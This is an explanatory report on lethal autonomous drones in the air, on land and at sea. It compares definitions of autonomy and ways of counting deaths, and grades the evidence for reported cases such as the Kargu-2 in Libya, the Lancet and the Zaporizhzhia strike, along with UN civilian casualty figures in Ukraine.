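# Lethal autonomous drones in the air, on land and at sea, and how many people they could kill by 2100

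## What makes a drone autonomous and which deaths count

A lethal autonomous drone is an armed, uncrewed vehicle that, once a person has launched it, picks out and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. It may work in the air, on land, on the water or under it. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and campaigners say "killer robots". Both terms also cover weapons that are not drones, such as the automatic, radar-guided guns that navies have used against incoming missiles since the early 1980s. These weapons are defined by what they do rather than what they look like, as the Turkish news site Anews explained in November 2026. Many military drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons, including those naval guns, contain no artificial intelligence in the current sense.

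Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict such weapons by treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed to keep talking for two more years. They argue partly about how many people the weapons kill now and could kill over the rest of the century. Any figure depends on which deaths we attribute to the weapons, and to decide that, we have to examine what happens during a single attack.

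### The steps of an attack

Military writers treat an attack as a sequence. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence policy think tank, gives its usual names as the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". This section divides it into seven steps: a person or machine searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, selects it as the target, approves the attack, strikes, and assesses the result.

Drones can attack a parked enemy supply truck with different degrees of autonomy. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, spots the truck, identifies it as military, decides to hit it and steers until impact. If the drone has terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the truck, decides to hit it and marks it on the screen, but software steers the drone for the last stretch. A loitering munition, which is a single-use armed drone that waits over an area before it attacks, may fly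 a search pattern by itself and flag the truck to an operator, who approves or rejects the attack. With a fully autonomous weapon, a person sets the area and the kind of target beforehand, and the weapon finds and attacks the truck without anyone having looked at it.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Loitering munition with an operator | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
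| Search | Person | Person | Machine flies the pattern, person watches | Machine, within an area a person set |
| Detect | Person | Person | Machine or person | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Person, sometimes prompted by software | Machine, against a stored profile |
| Select | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Person | Person | Nobody, for the individual attack |
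| Strike | Person steers to impact | Machine steers the last stretch | Machine or person | Machine |
| Assess | Person, often through a second drone | Person, often through a second drone | Person, often through a second drone | Person afterwards, or nobody |

Not every loitering munition belongs in the fourth column, because the term describes how a weapon flies, not who decides whether to attack. Israel's Harpy loiters, but it belongs in the last column because it compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval.

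The term "fully autonomous" also overstates what current weapons can do. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) compares them with the whole NATO targeting process, in which staff gather intelligence on possible targets, check its quality, review the legal position, rank the candidates and confirm that the object in view is the one on the list. No deployed weapon does all of this, and Sari thinks none will soon, because a drone has too little computing power and too little of the wider intelligence picture. Deployed weapons can do only the last part of the process, searching a given area for members of a given category and firing on a match. A machine "selects" a target only in the sense that it matches sensor data to a profile that people wrote.

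Much of the literature reduces the distinctions in the table to a phrase about where the person stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack. A human *on* the loop can stop an attack but need not approve it, so the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. A human *out of* the loop has no part in the individual attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first arrangement roughly to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to "operator-supervised" ones, while the US Congressional Research Service equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy. The phrases are handy, but they leave out how long the operator has to object. An operator on the loop has real power over the outcome with two minutes to object, but very little with two seconds.

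### Three definitions, and weapons on which they disagree

The most widely quoted definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator chooses the target. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank, so an operator who tells a weapon to hunt for any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the Pentagon's sense.

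The same weapon can therefore change category from one launch to the next. *Agenda item 5(b)*, a statement to other governments (United States, 2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator launches it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage one or more targets without human intervention (ICRC 2026). In 2015 it explained that "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

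The third definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which drafts proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In December 2025 the group's working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covered any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person had set the parameters of the target. In March 2026 the group added an exception, which Sari quotes in its June form. Under it, the definition does not apply when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported at a meeting to prepare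 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, according to a machine-made UN transcript, he read out his understanding of the definition. He said that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, and that a "specific group" is one the attackers have themselves picked out, such as a particular formation, rather than a class of targets within which the system finds its own victims.

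The three definitions give the same answer for most weapons, but they differ when a person selects a group of targets and the weapon chooses among them. Suppose an operator sees ten enemy tanks moving together and launches a munition that picks one of the ten. The Pentagon classes this munition as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. The CCW definition, as the chair reads it, also excludes it. The Red Cross definition has no exception for groups, so on its plain wording the munition is autonomous, because no person chose which tank crew would die. One could reply that the operator did intervene by picking the formation, and the definition does not specify how close to the strike the intervention has to come.

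Even close allies disagree about which weapons are autonomous. The Phalanx, a gun that warships use against incoming missiles, searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. That fits the American description of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. By Sari's account, however, Britain suggested in 2018 that a Phalanx can detect a target from parameters that its controller specified but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Britain was asking for something like judgement, while the Pentagon's test is only whether an operator still has a step to perform. Hardly any existing weapon meets the British standard, so using it would bring any count of deaths from autonomous weapons close to zero by definition. The American test is more useful for counting because an investigator could in principle find out whether an operator still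 had a step to perform.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon, so it already covers autonomous weapons without a new treaty. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate.

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
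- **Precaution:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

These duties bind people and states, not machines, and the difficulty is when people can carry them out. In a remotely piloted attack, the person checking a truck is watching it, but in an autonomous attack, a person may have last exercised judgement hours earlier, about trucks in general. The ICRC holds that people must complete the legal checks before they activate the weapon. Sari argues that they cannot fully do so, because they must verify the actual person or object under attack, and at launch nobody yet knows which one that will be. If so, they cannot complete the proportionality assessment at launch either, because it presupposes a verified military target.

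A target can stop being lawful before an autonomous weapon strikes it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Tanks, warships and radars do not change status like this, so the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to such objects and ban those that target people. A person's status can change faster than a bus's, because attacking soldiers becomes unlawful as soon as they are wounded or surrender.

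The counts below include deaths whether or not the attack was lawful. They cover both soldiers whom drones kill lawfully and civilians whom drones kill by mistake.

### Three ways of counting

The strict count includes deaths from attacks in which the machine selected the target and no person approved it. The broad count adds deaths from attacks in which a person chose the target and software completed the attack. The all-drone count includes every death from an armed drone, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

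Suppose a brigade sends three drones against a supply column on a forest road. A pilot flies the first by video into a truck, killing two soldiers. The pilot of the second marks another truck and then loses the radio link to jamming, but the software guides the drone to the target, killing three soldiers. The third is programmed to search two kilometres of road for military vehicles. It finds a match and strikes it, killing three soldiers and a civilian mechanic riding with them. The strict count includes only the third drone's four deaths. The broad count adds the second drone's three, making seven, and the all-drone count is nine. A newspaper could defend reporting any of these figures as the number killed by "AI drones".

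Which counts include the mechanic's death depends on what the operator did. If the operator had seen a picture of the vehicle and pressed "approve" before the software flew the drone in, the death would leave the strict count but stay in the broad one. If the operator had steered the drone all the way, the death would appear only in the all-drone count, even if software had first suggested the vehicle. If the operator could have called off the attack but did nothing, the death would still belong in the strict count, because failing to object is not approving. If the operator had picked out the column as a group and let the drone choose the vehicle, the death would be broad under the Pentagon's definition but strict under the plain wording of the Red Cross's.

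After its link had gone, the second drone might also lose track of the truck the pilot marked and strike a farm lorry instead. These deaths would fit the strict count better because no one approved an attack on the lorry, though a military spokesman would probably describe the weapon as under human control.

All three counts exclude two large groups of deaths. The first is deaths from attacks in which software recommends a target and a crew or an artillery battery attacks it. Israel's Habsora, for example, reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. It may greatly affect how many people a war kills, but it is not a weapon or a drone. The second group is deaths from mines. A mine kills without anyone's approval, but it reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between targets. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, and the CCW group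 leaves them to an older protocol.

Of the three counts, the all-drone count is the only one that an outsider can attempt from wreckage and video, and even that would have many gaps. Distinguishing the strict count from the broad one requires knowing what the operator saw and pressed, and which mode the weapon was running in. Armies seldom publish either. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack. A low strict count may therefore mean that few such attacks happen, or that few people can recognise one.

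### Why armed forces move towards autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate reason to make drones autonomous. The pilot of a radio-controlled drone sends commands and receives video over a radio link. An enemy can cut both by flooding the frequencies with noise, and the pilot tends to lose the picture near the target, where the defender's jammers are close. Software on board doesn't need the link. But a drone can withstand jamming without software that chooses the target. Terminal guidance, in which software steers only the final approach, is enough if the pilot has already chosen the target, and the pilot can stay in control to the end if the drone trails a fibre-optic cable.

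It is harder to decide what a drone should do if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 rules barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications from selecting any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has a more general rule, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. But an army that has lost half its drones to jamming has an obvious motive to let them choose their own targets.

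Speed matters most in defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. One operator can deal with one such missile, but if ten arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each. Drones launched in the hundreds would leave far too little time for each one. The Pentagon's directive therefore exempts supervised autonomous weapons from special senior approval when they defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. These weapons may become very common and still add little to the strict count, because they mostly destroy other machines. The deaths they do cause are likely to be accidents, such as the system mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile.

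The shortage of operators pushes armies further toward autonomy than either of these pressures. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army that wants a thousand in the air at once must find a thousand trained people and replace those it loses. If one person can supervise twenty drones, it needs fifty. But if each of those twenty drones needs one decision a minute, the supervisor has three seconds per decision, without a break, and approval becomes a reflex. A human is still formally in the loop, so the resulting deaths stay out of the strict count. If the army then removes the approval step, it saves three seconds per decision, and all of those deaths enter the strict count.

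## Reported attacks and fielded systems in the air, on land and at sea

Armies that are short of pilots and under constant jamming have good reasons to stop requiring a human to approve each strike. The public evidence that any army has done so, and killed someone as a result, consists of a few reported attacks, nearly all by aerial drones. The strongest report rests on wreckage that journalists photographed, and the weakest on a post by a Russian military channel.

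### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish military support, began an offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, its rival in Libya's civil war. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

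The passage does not show that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, though many people have since cited it as the first such killing. Because of the "or", a reader cannot tell whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone with a pilot hit any particular convoy. "Remotely engaged" fits a pilot better than a machine acting by itself. The remark about programming also reads more like a description of what the munitions could do than an account of one attack. A munition that can attack without a link may also be able to attack with one, and the passage does not show which way the crews used it.

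The panel also did not report a death. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) and *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, both noted that the experts had not said whether anyone was hurt. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) read the experts as implying that soldiers probably died. The phrase "hunted down" supports that reading but does not confirm it. The remains of one Kargu-2 show that the weapon was in Libya, although Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* noted that it was unclear who had launched it.

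### Drones that finish an attack a person has begun

An operator still picks the target for most loitering munitions in the war in Ukraine. For a long time, their price limited how many an army could fire. Fortune (2022) cited reports that the American Switchblade cost as much as $70,000 with its launch and control equipment. The United States was then sending Ukraine 100 of them. Russia's counterpart, the Lancet, costs about $50,000.

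*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Russian crews use the Lancet. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew chooses a target and sends its position and picture to the Lancet. One operator says that near the end of the flight he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" of steering into the target. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes footage consistent with his account. The operator holds a rocket launcher inside a square frame on the screen, a green border appears with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair then stays on the launcher until impact.

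The Molniya offers the same function at a low price. Volunteers first built this foam and plywood aircraft in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. The first version cost about $300. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version now carries basic machine vision. The operator marks a target, and the software tracks the shape that stands out from the background and steers the aircraft towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not recognise the shape as a tank or a van. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

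Ukraine has similar systems. A 2024 New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, described the head of the drone company Vyriy riding a motorcycle down a dirt path while a quadcopter that had locked on to him followed without a pilot. Intercepted combat video in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows a drone losing its signal several times. The screen then displays a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target, and the drone locks on. In October 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya drones add machine vision tracking* that such systems were "no longer news" on small piloted drones. He thought guiding a larger fixed-wing drone in wind was harder, and said Russia was doing it mainly to hit distant targets, where the radio link fails near the ground.

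The software has sometimes failed. *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle and then swerves into a pile of debris. It found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies struggled to bring machine learning to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Adoption had resumed by 2026, when Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, reported that both sides were fielding drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack by themselves.

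Terminal guidance is therefore in routine use on both sides, and it has very probably killed people. Those deaths belong in the broad count, but nobody has counted them separately, because a video of a strike seldom shows whether a pilot or software was steering the drone. The number could be large even on cautious assumptions. If one Molniya-2 launch in a hundred ended with software steering the drone into a target and killing one person, that model alone would have added 22 deaths in September 2025. We invented the one-in-a-hundred rate for illustration, and no published source lets us replace it with a measured one.

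Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, also belongs in this group, if it involved autonomy at all. Ukrainian agents reportedly smuggled dozens of small attack drones into Russia on trucks and released them close to the bases. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged up to 41 aircraft, a loss of between $2 billion and $7 billion. The drones were first-person-view models, which a pilot normally flies using the drone's camera. People reportedly spent a year and a half planning which bases to hit. Any deaths would belong in the broad count only if software took over from the pilots when a link failed, and in the strict count only if a drone chose which bomber to hit. The published figures cover damage to aircraft, so the operation shows how much a few dozen cheap drones can destroy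 but provides very little evidence about deaths.

### Drones that may have chosen their own targets

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer claimed that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a report by Matthew Sparkes in *New Scientist*, describes a single test near Bakhmut. A crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

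If that is accurate, both deaths belong in the strict count under any of the definitions above, because a person chose only an area. But the evidence is weak. A drone-maker who described the weapon said it had no connection to its crew and sent back no video. Somebody must therefore have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a second drone overhead, and must also have ruled out every other weapon in use on that stretch of front. No published wreckage or footage does this. The claim also comes from a company that sells drones, and was made two years after the event.

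#### The V2U

Ukrainian specialists have taken apart captured examples of Russia's V2U, a small winged drone with strike and reconnaissance versions. According to CSIS, those from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, but had a camera and a computer powerful enough to run image recognition. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

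This inference is reasonable for the later drones but weaker for the most striking incident in CSIS's account. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled above it, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones. But the drones that Ukraine recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator who saw the vehicles on a video feed could have ordered the same detour, and the flight path would have looked much the same from the ground. CSIS suggests that the drones may coordinate by recognising the markings on one another's wings, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this.

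CSIS refers to civilian casualties from the V2U without giving a number. "Casualties" usually includes the wounded, so the word doesn't establish that anyone died.

#### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that a small Russian drone came down near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and then find its exact target, most likely a propane tank, by itself.

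Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian outlet in exile, gives the evidence for this account. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, inside drones from the attacks. Officials said the memory was not encrypted and held pictures of the terrain along the route, as well as code showing which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

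Of these findings, only the code for recognising targets shows that the drone was meant to select something, and the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials that the code exists. A drone without an antenna or a radio signal has no pilot steering it by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The camera, computer and terrain pictures could serve for navigation alone, by matching landmarks to the stored images. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed one of its modules, but that doesn't establish what software was on it. The two wrecks that officials showed to reporters had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The three deaths are beyond reasonable doubt, but the autonomy of that particular drone is a probable inference from others like it.

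The deaths could count as broad under the Pentagon's definition and strict under the Red Cross's, because a person chose the gas station and the drone was to choose among the objects in it, much like the earlier munition that picks one tank from a formation. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, stressed the human role and called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were "making decisions to strike".

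The choice of target did not obviously cause the deaths either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a building. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. If the gas station had no military use, someone breached the rule of distinction by programming the drone to go there. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at army recruitment centres. Kramer writes that the reason for choosing such targets is unclear.

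Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza added that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

#### The face-locking drone

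A report of a Ukrainian weapon that picks out people by their faces has spread despite weak evidence. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, mentions "early reports" of a drone that locks on to Russian soldiers' faces "and then fires", but names no source in its text. UNITED24 Media's *Russia claims Ukraine is using AI drones that lock onto faces* attributes a very similar claim to "Dva Mayora", a Russian military channel that supports the war, and adds that nobody has independently verified it.

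According to the Russian account, the drone guides itself towards a person by the outline of a face and by body heat. That would require it to detect a human being, which is much easier than recognising a particular individual. The account also fits ordinary terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and the drone then follows it. Vyriy's quadcopter followed a man on a motorcycle, and a video of that chase would not have shown that a colleague had first chosen him as the target. Dva Mayora has an obvious interest in portraying Ukraine as a user of unlawful weapons. The report remains an allegation by one side until someone produces a captured drone or publishes its software.

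Founders Pledge also writes that "slaughterbots" are a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, while Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* disagrees in its title. Much of this disagreement disappears if terminal guidance is treated as a separate category. Drones with terminal guidance, which finish an attack by themselves, are common, but drones that choose whom to attack are rare or experimental, as far as anyone outside the two armies can tell. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's partial autonomy is most advanced in the air and that human oversight is still critical to decisions to attack.

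### On land

Ukraine also uses armed robots on wheels and tracks, and people still controlled them according to reporting from the spring of 2026. Roboneers, a Ukrainian company that appears in the same 2024 report as Vyriy, has developed an automated gun turret. But there is no well-documented case of a ground robot selecting and killing a person without human approval.

Such a death would be most likely at a guarded border. South Korea and Israel have installed sentry guns, which are fixed turrets that have sensors and can fire at people and vehicles. A sentry gun has an easier task than a mobile robot because it watches the same ground every day, and in a closed strip where nobody is supposed to be, its software only needs to detect a person. But it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer or a defector, and entering a forbidden zone does not make someone a lawful target. A software setting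 that outsiders cannot inspect may determine whether the gun waits for an operator before firing.

Elsewhere the ground is an obstacle for robots that travel on it. If a drone is flying at 100 metres, a two-metre wall 300 metres away hides a strip about six metres deep from its camera. The same wall hides everyone behind it from a ground robot whose camera sits one metre up. Hedges, rubble, smoke and long grass also block the robot's view, so it sees its targets late, only in part and often at close range. It must also find a way through mud, ditches and wire. A drone in open sky can usually fly straight, though the one in Zaporizhzhia lost that advantage once it came down among buildings.

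Ground robots also face less pressure to become autonomous. A robot on tracks that loses its link can stop and wait for it to return, while a small flying drone has only minutes of battery left and must attack, land or crash. But most potential victims are on the ground, including civilians, the wounded, soldiers trying to surrender, and the robot's own side. If developers solve the problem of clutter before that of telling these people apart, ground robots would add far more to the strict count than they do now.

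Most autonomous weapons already in regular use on land are defensive. Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena are mounted on armoured vehicles, where they detect incoming rockets and missiles and destroy them before they hit. They act too quickly for a person to approve each shot, and they aim at objects rather than people. Like the guns on warships, they are not included in the drone counts because they are fixed to crewed vehicles.

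### At sea

Since 2022 Ukraine has sent explosive motorboats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, generally with an operator steering by satellite link. It has also begun to use underwater drones, and in December 2025 its security service claimed to have hit a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk with one. Russia denied any damage. In both kinds of attack, an operator or planner picks the ship, often one lying in a known harbour, and software at most completes the approach.

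The best-examined claim of autonomy at sea comes from ZALA Aero, which says its Lancet drone has hit fast Ukrainian boats such as the Magura V7, an uncrewed vessel that reportedly carries American air-to-air missiles. If true, this would suggest that software can steer a munition into a small target that is speeding and turning. But according to CSIS, Ukrainian technical specialists doubt that the last phase of the attack was autonomous, because the manoeuvres in the video look like those of a human pilot. Even if ZALA Aero is right, the attack would not add to any count of deaths, because the boat had no crew.

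Open water suits autonomous weapons much better than a village street does. In clear weather, a camera 1.5 metres above the sea can see the top of a ship 20 metres tall from about 20 kilometres away, with nothing in between. Ships are large, hot and metallic, and there are few of them. A warship also does not change status between launch and strike, unlike the civilian bus in the earlier example. Autonomy is also useful underwater because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater and sound carries little data, so a drone without a cable cannot easily send its operator a picture to approve.

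The risk at sea differs in that deaths from autonomous weapons would probably come in a few large events. A weapon that mistakes a ferry or a fishing boat for a naval vessel may kill everyone aboard, and in a lawful attack a single torpedo can sink a ship with a crew of two hundred. Years without any deaths would therefore tell us little about the danger.

Navies are building larger uncrewed vessels, and the US Navy plans to arm those that grew out of the Ghost Fleet Overlord programme. An extreme case is the nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that the United States accused Russia in 2018 of developing. It would steer itself for thousands of kilometres, but a person would presumably have chosen the target port or city. The broad count would include its victims, and a single use could kill more people than everything else in that count combined.

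The sea also has the oldest weapons that kill without approval, naval mines. Navies have laid them for centuries, and a mine can sink whatever sets it off long after the crew that laid it has gone. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whom Live Science interviewed about Libya, described landmines as essentially simple autonomous weapons, and the description also fits naval mines. The three counts exclude mines, although some Cold War mines came close to selecting a target by releasing a torpedo when they detected a submarine. Ship defence guns such as the Phalanx do select their targets, and navies' long reliance on them shows that armed forces will accept full autonomy where the target is a missile, the sky around it is nearly empty and the alternative is losing the ship.

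### How firm each case is

The table grades one claim for each case. "Confirmed" means independent evidence or open, long-standing practice supports the claim. "Probable" means physical evidence or an official admission supports it, but outsiders have not been able to check the decisive part. "Disputed" means the claim relies on the word of an interested party, or the evidence fits another explanation equally well.

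| Case | Claim | What a person decided | Grade | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Munitions attacked troops without an operator | Programming and launch; the rest is unknown | Disputed | None established |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Drones selected soldiers | The area, and an instruction to hit everything in it | Disputed | Two, on a manufacturer's word |
| Lancet and Molniya, Ukraine | Software completes attacks | The individual target | Confirmed | Very likely, but nobody has isolated them |
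| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Drones hit up to 41 aircraft | The bases and the type of target, at least | Attack confirmed, role of software unsettled | Not in the damage figures |
| Seven V2Us, May 2025 | The group left its route and selected a target | The original mission | Disputed | No figure |
| V2U, late 2025 | Drones select targets without any link | The mission | Probable | No figure |
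| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The drone was to select a tank by itself | The gas station | Probable | Three, confirmed |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Systems select targets independently | Not public | Probable | None reported |
| Face-locking drone | The drone selects soldiers by face and heat | Not known | Disputed | None confirmed |
| Lancet against Magura V7 | Software flew the final approach | The target, and probably the approach too | Disputed | None, as the boat had no crew |
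| Ship defence guns | Guns select and fire without approval | Switching to automatic mode | Confirmed | Outside the drone counts |

Only two of these cases give a number of deaths that could enter the strict count, and together they come to five. Five is not an estimate of the real total, because the cases don't show what share of such deaths become public. The total would be ten if half do, and 500 if one in a hundred does.

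Probably only a small share of autonomous attacks becomes known, because a piloted drone, a drone with terminal guidance and a fully autonomous one can have the same airframe, fly the same path and leave the same crater. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the onboard computer, which the warhead usually destroys. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode and so killed nobody.

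People who know how a drone was operating often have reasons to misreport it. Manufacturers gain customers by overstating their products' autonomy, as ZALA Aero may have done with the Magura. Armies accuse their enemies of using killer robots but have legal and diplomatic reasons to keep quiet about their own. Ukrainian officials who publicise Nvidia chips in Russian wreckage also want tighter export controls. That aim affects which findings they publish but doesn't make the findings false.

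Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. One paragraph by the UN panel led to years of articles about Libya. Meduza, The Insider and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all repeated Kramer's investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike, so the four reports provide only one independent account. Even a complete list of victims would not show how many people are killed per thousand drones launched with permission to select their own targets, because no army publishes the number of such launches.

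## Counts of people killed by drones

Investigators rarely establish how much of an attack a drone carried out by itself, so nearly every published death toll counts all or some of the deaths from drones of any kind, autonomous or not. The most carefully checked tolls are also the smallest. UN staff in Ukraine, who verify civilian deaths one at a time, count hundreds a year. The Ukrainian military uses its own video to count Russian soldiers killed or wounded, and reports hundreds of thousands. A worldwide total therefore depends mostly on how accurate the military's count is and how many of those soldiers died.

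### Civilians in Ukraine

Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025, up from 226 in 2024, and injured 3,288, according to *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026). Most of these drones are first-person-view models, and near the front they hit people who are shopping, cycling or working in the yard. The mission publishes only deaths it has verified.

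The toll rose again in 2026. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives 418 deaths from short-range drones between January and June, nearly twice the 218 of a year earlier. That is also more than the 395 that UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reported for February 2022 to April 2025. Another 87 civilians died in September, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026), and 68 in October, according to the latest monthly update from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The total for those eight months is 573, so even without July and August, the 2026 toll almost matches that for all of 2025.

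Short-range drones usually kill more civilians near the front than any other weapon, but sometimes only slightly more. In December 2025 the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributed 58 such deaths to drones, 43 to artillery and 21 to bombs. In May 2026 it attributed 64 to drones and 57 to bombs, and by October glide bombs had overtaken drones, with 92 deaths.

The monitors count deaths from missiles and long-range drones together. These weapons cause most of the deaths in cities far from the front, and they killed 682 civilians in Ukraine in 2025. Other drones killed 577 civilians there that year, so the total for all drones is between 577, if missiles caused all 682 deaths, and 1,259, if long-range drones caused them all. The monitors call the long-range drones loitering munitions, although most of them fly straight to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

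These are minimum figures, and they are least complete on the Russian side of the front. In October 2026 the monitors verified 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory, while Russian officials announced at least 90 there and 59 more in Russia. Russian authorities reported 253 civilians killed by weapons of every kind in Russia in all of 2025, and UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) gives their figure for the first half of 2026 as 250. Russian officials have a motive to exaggerate, but the monitors have no access to Russia and would miss real deaths there too.

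### Soldiers in Ukraine

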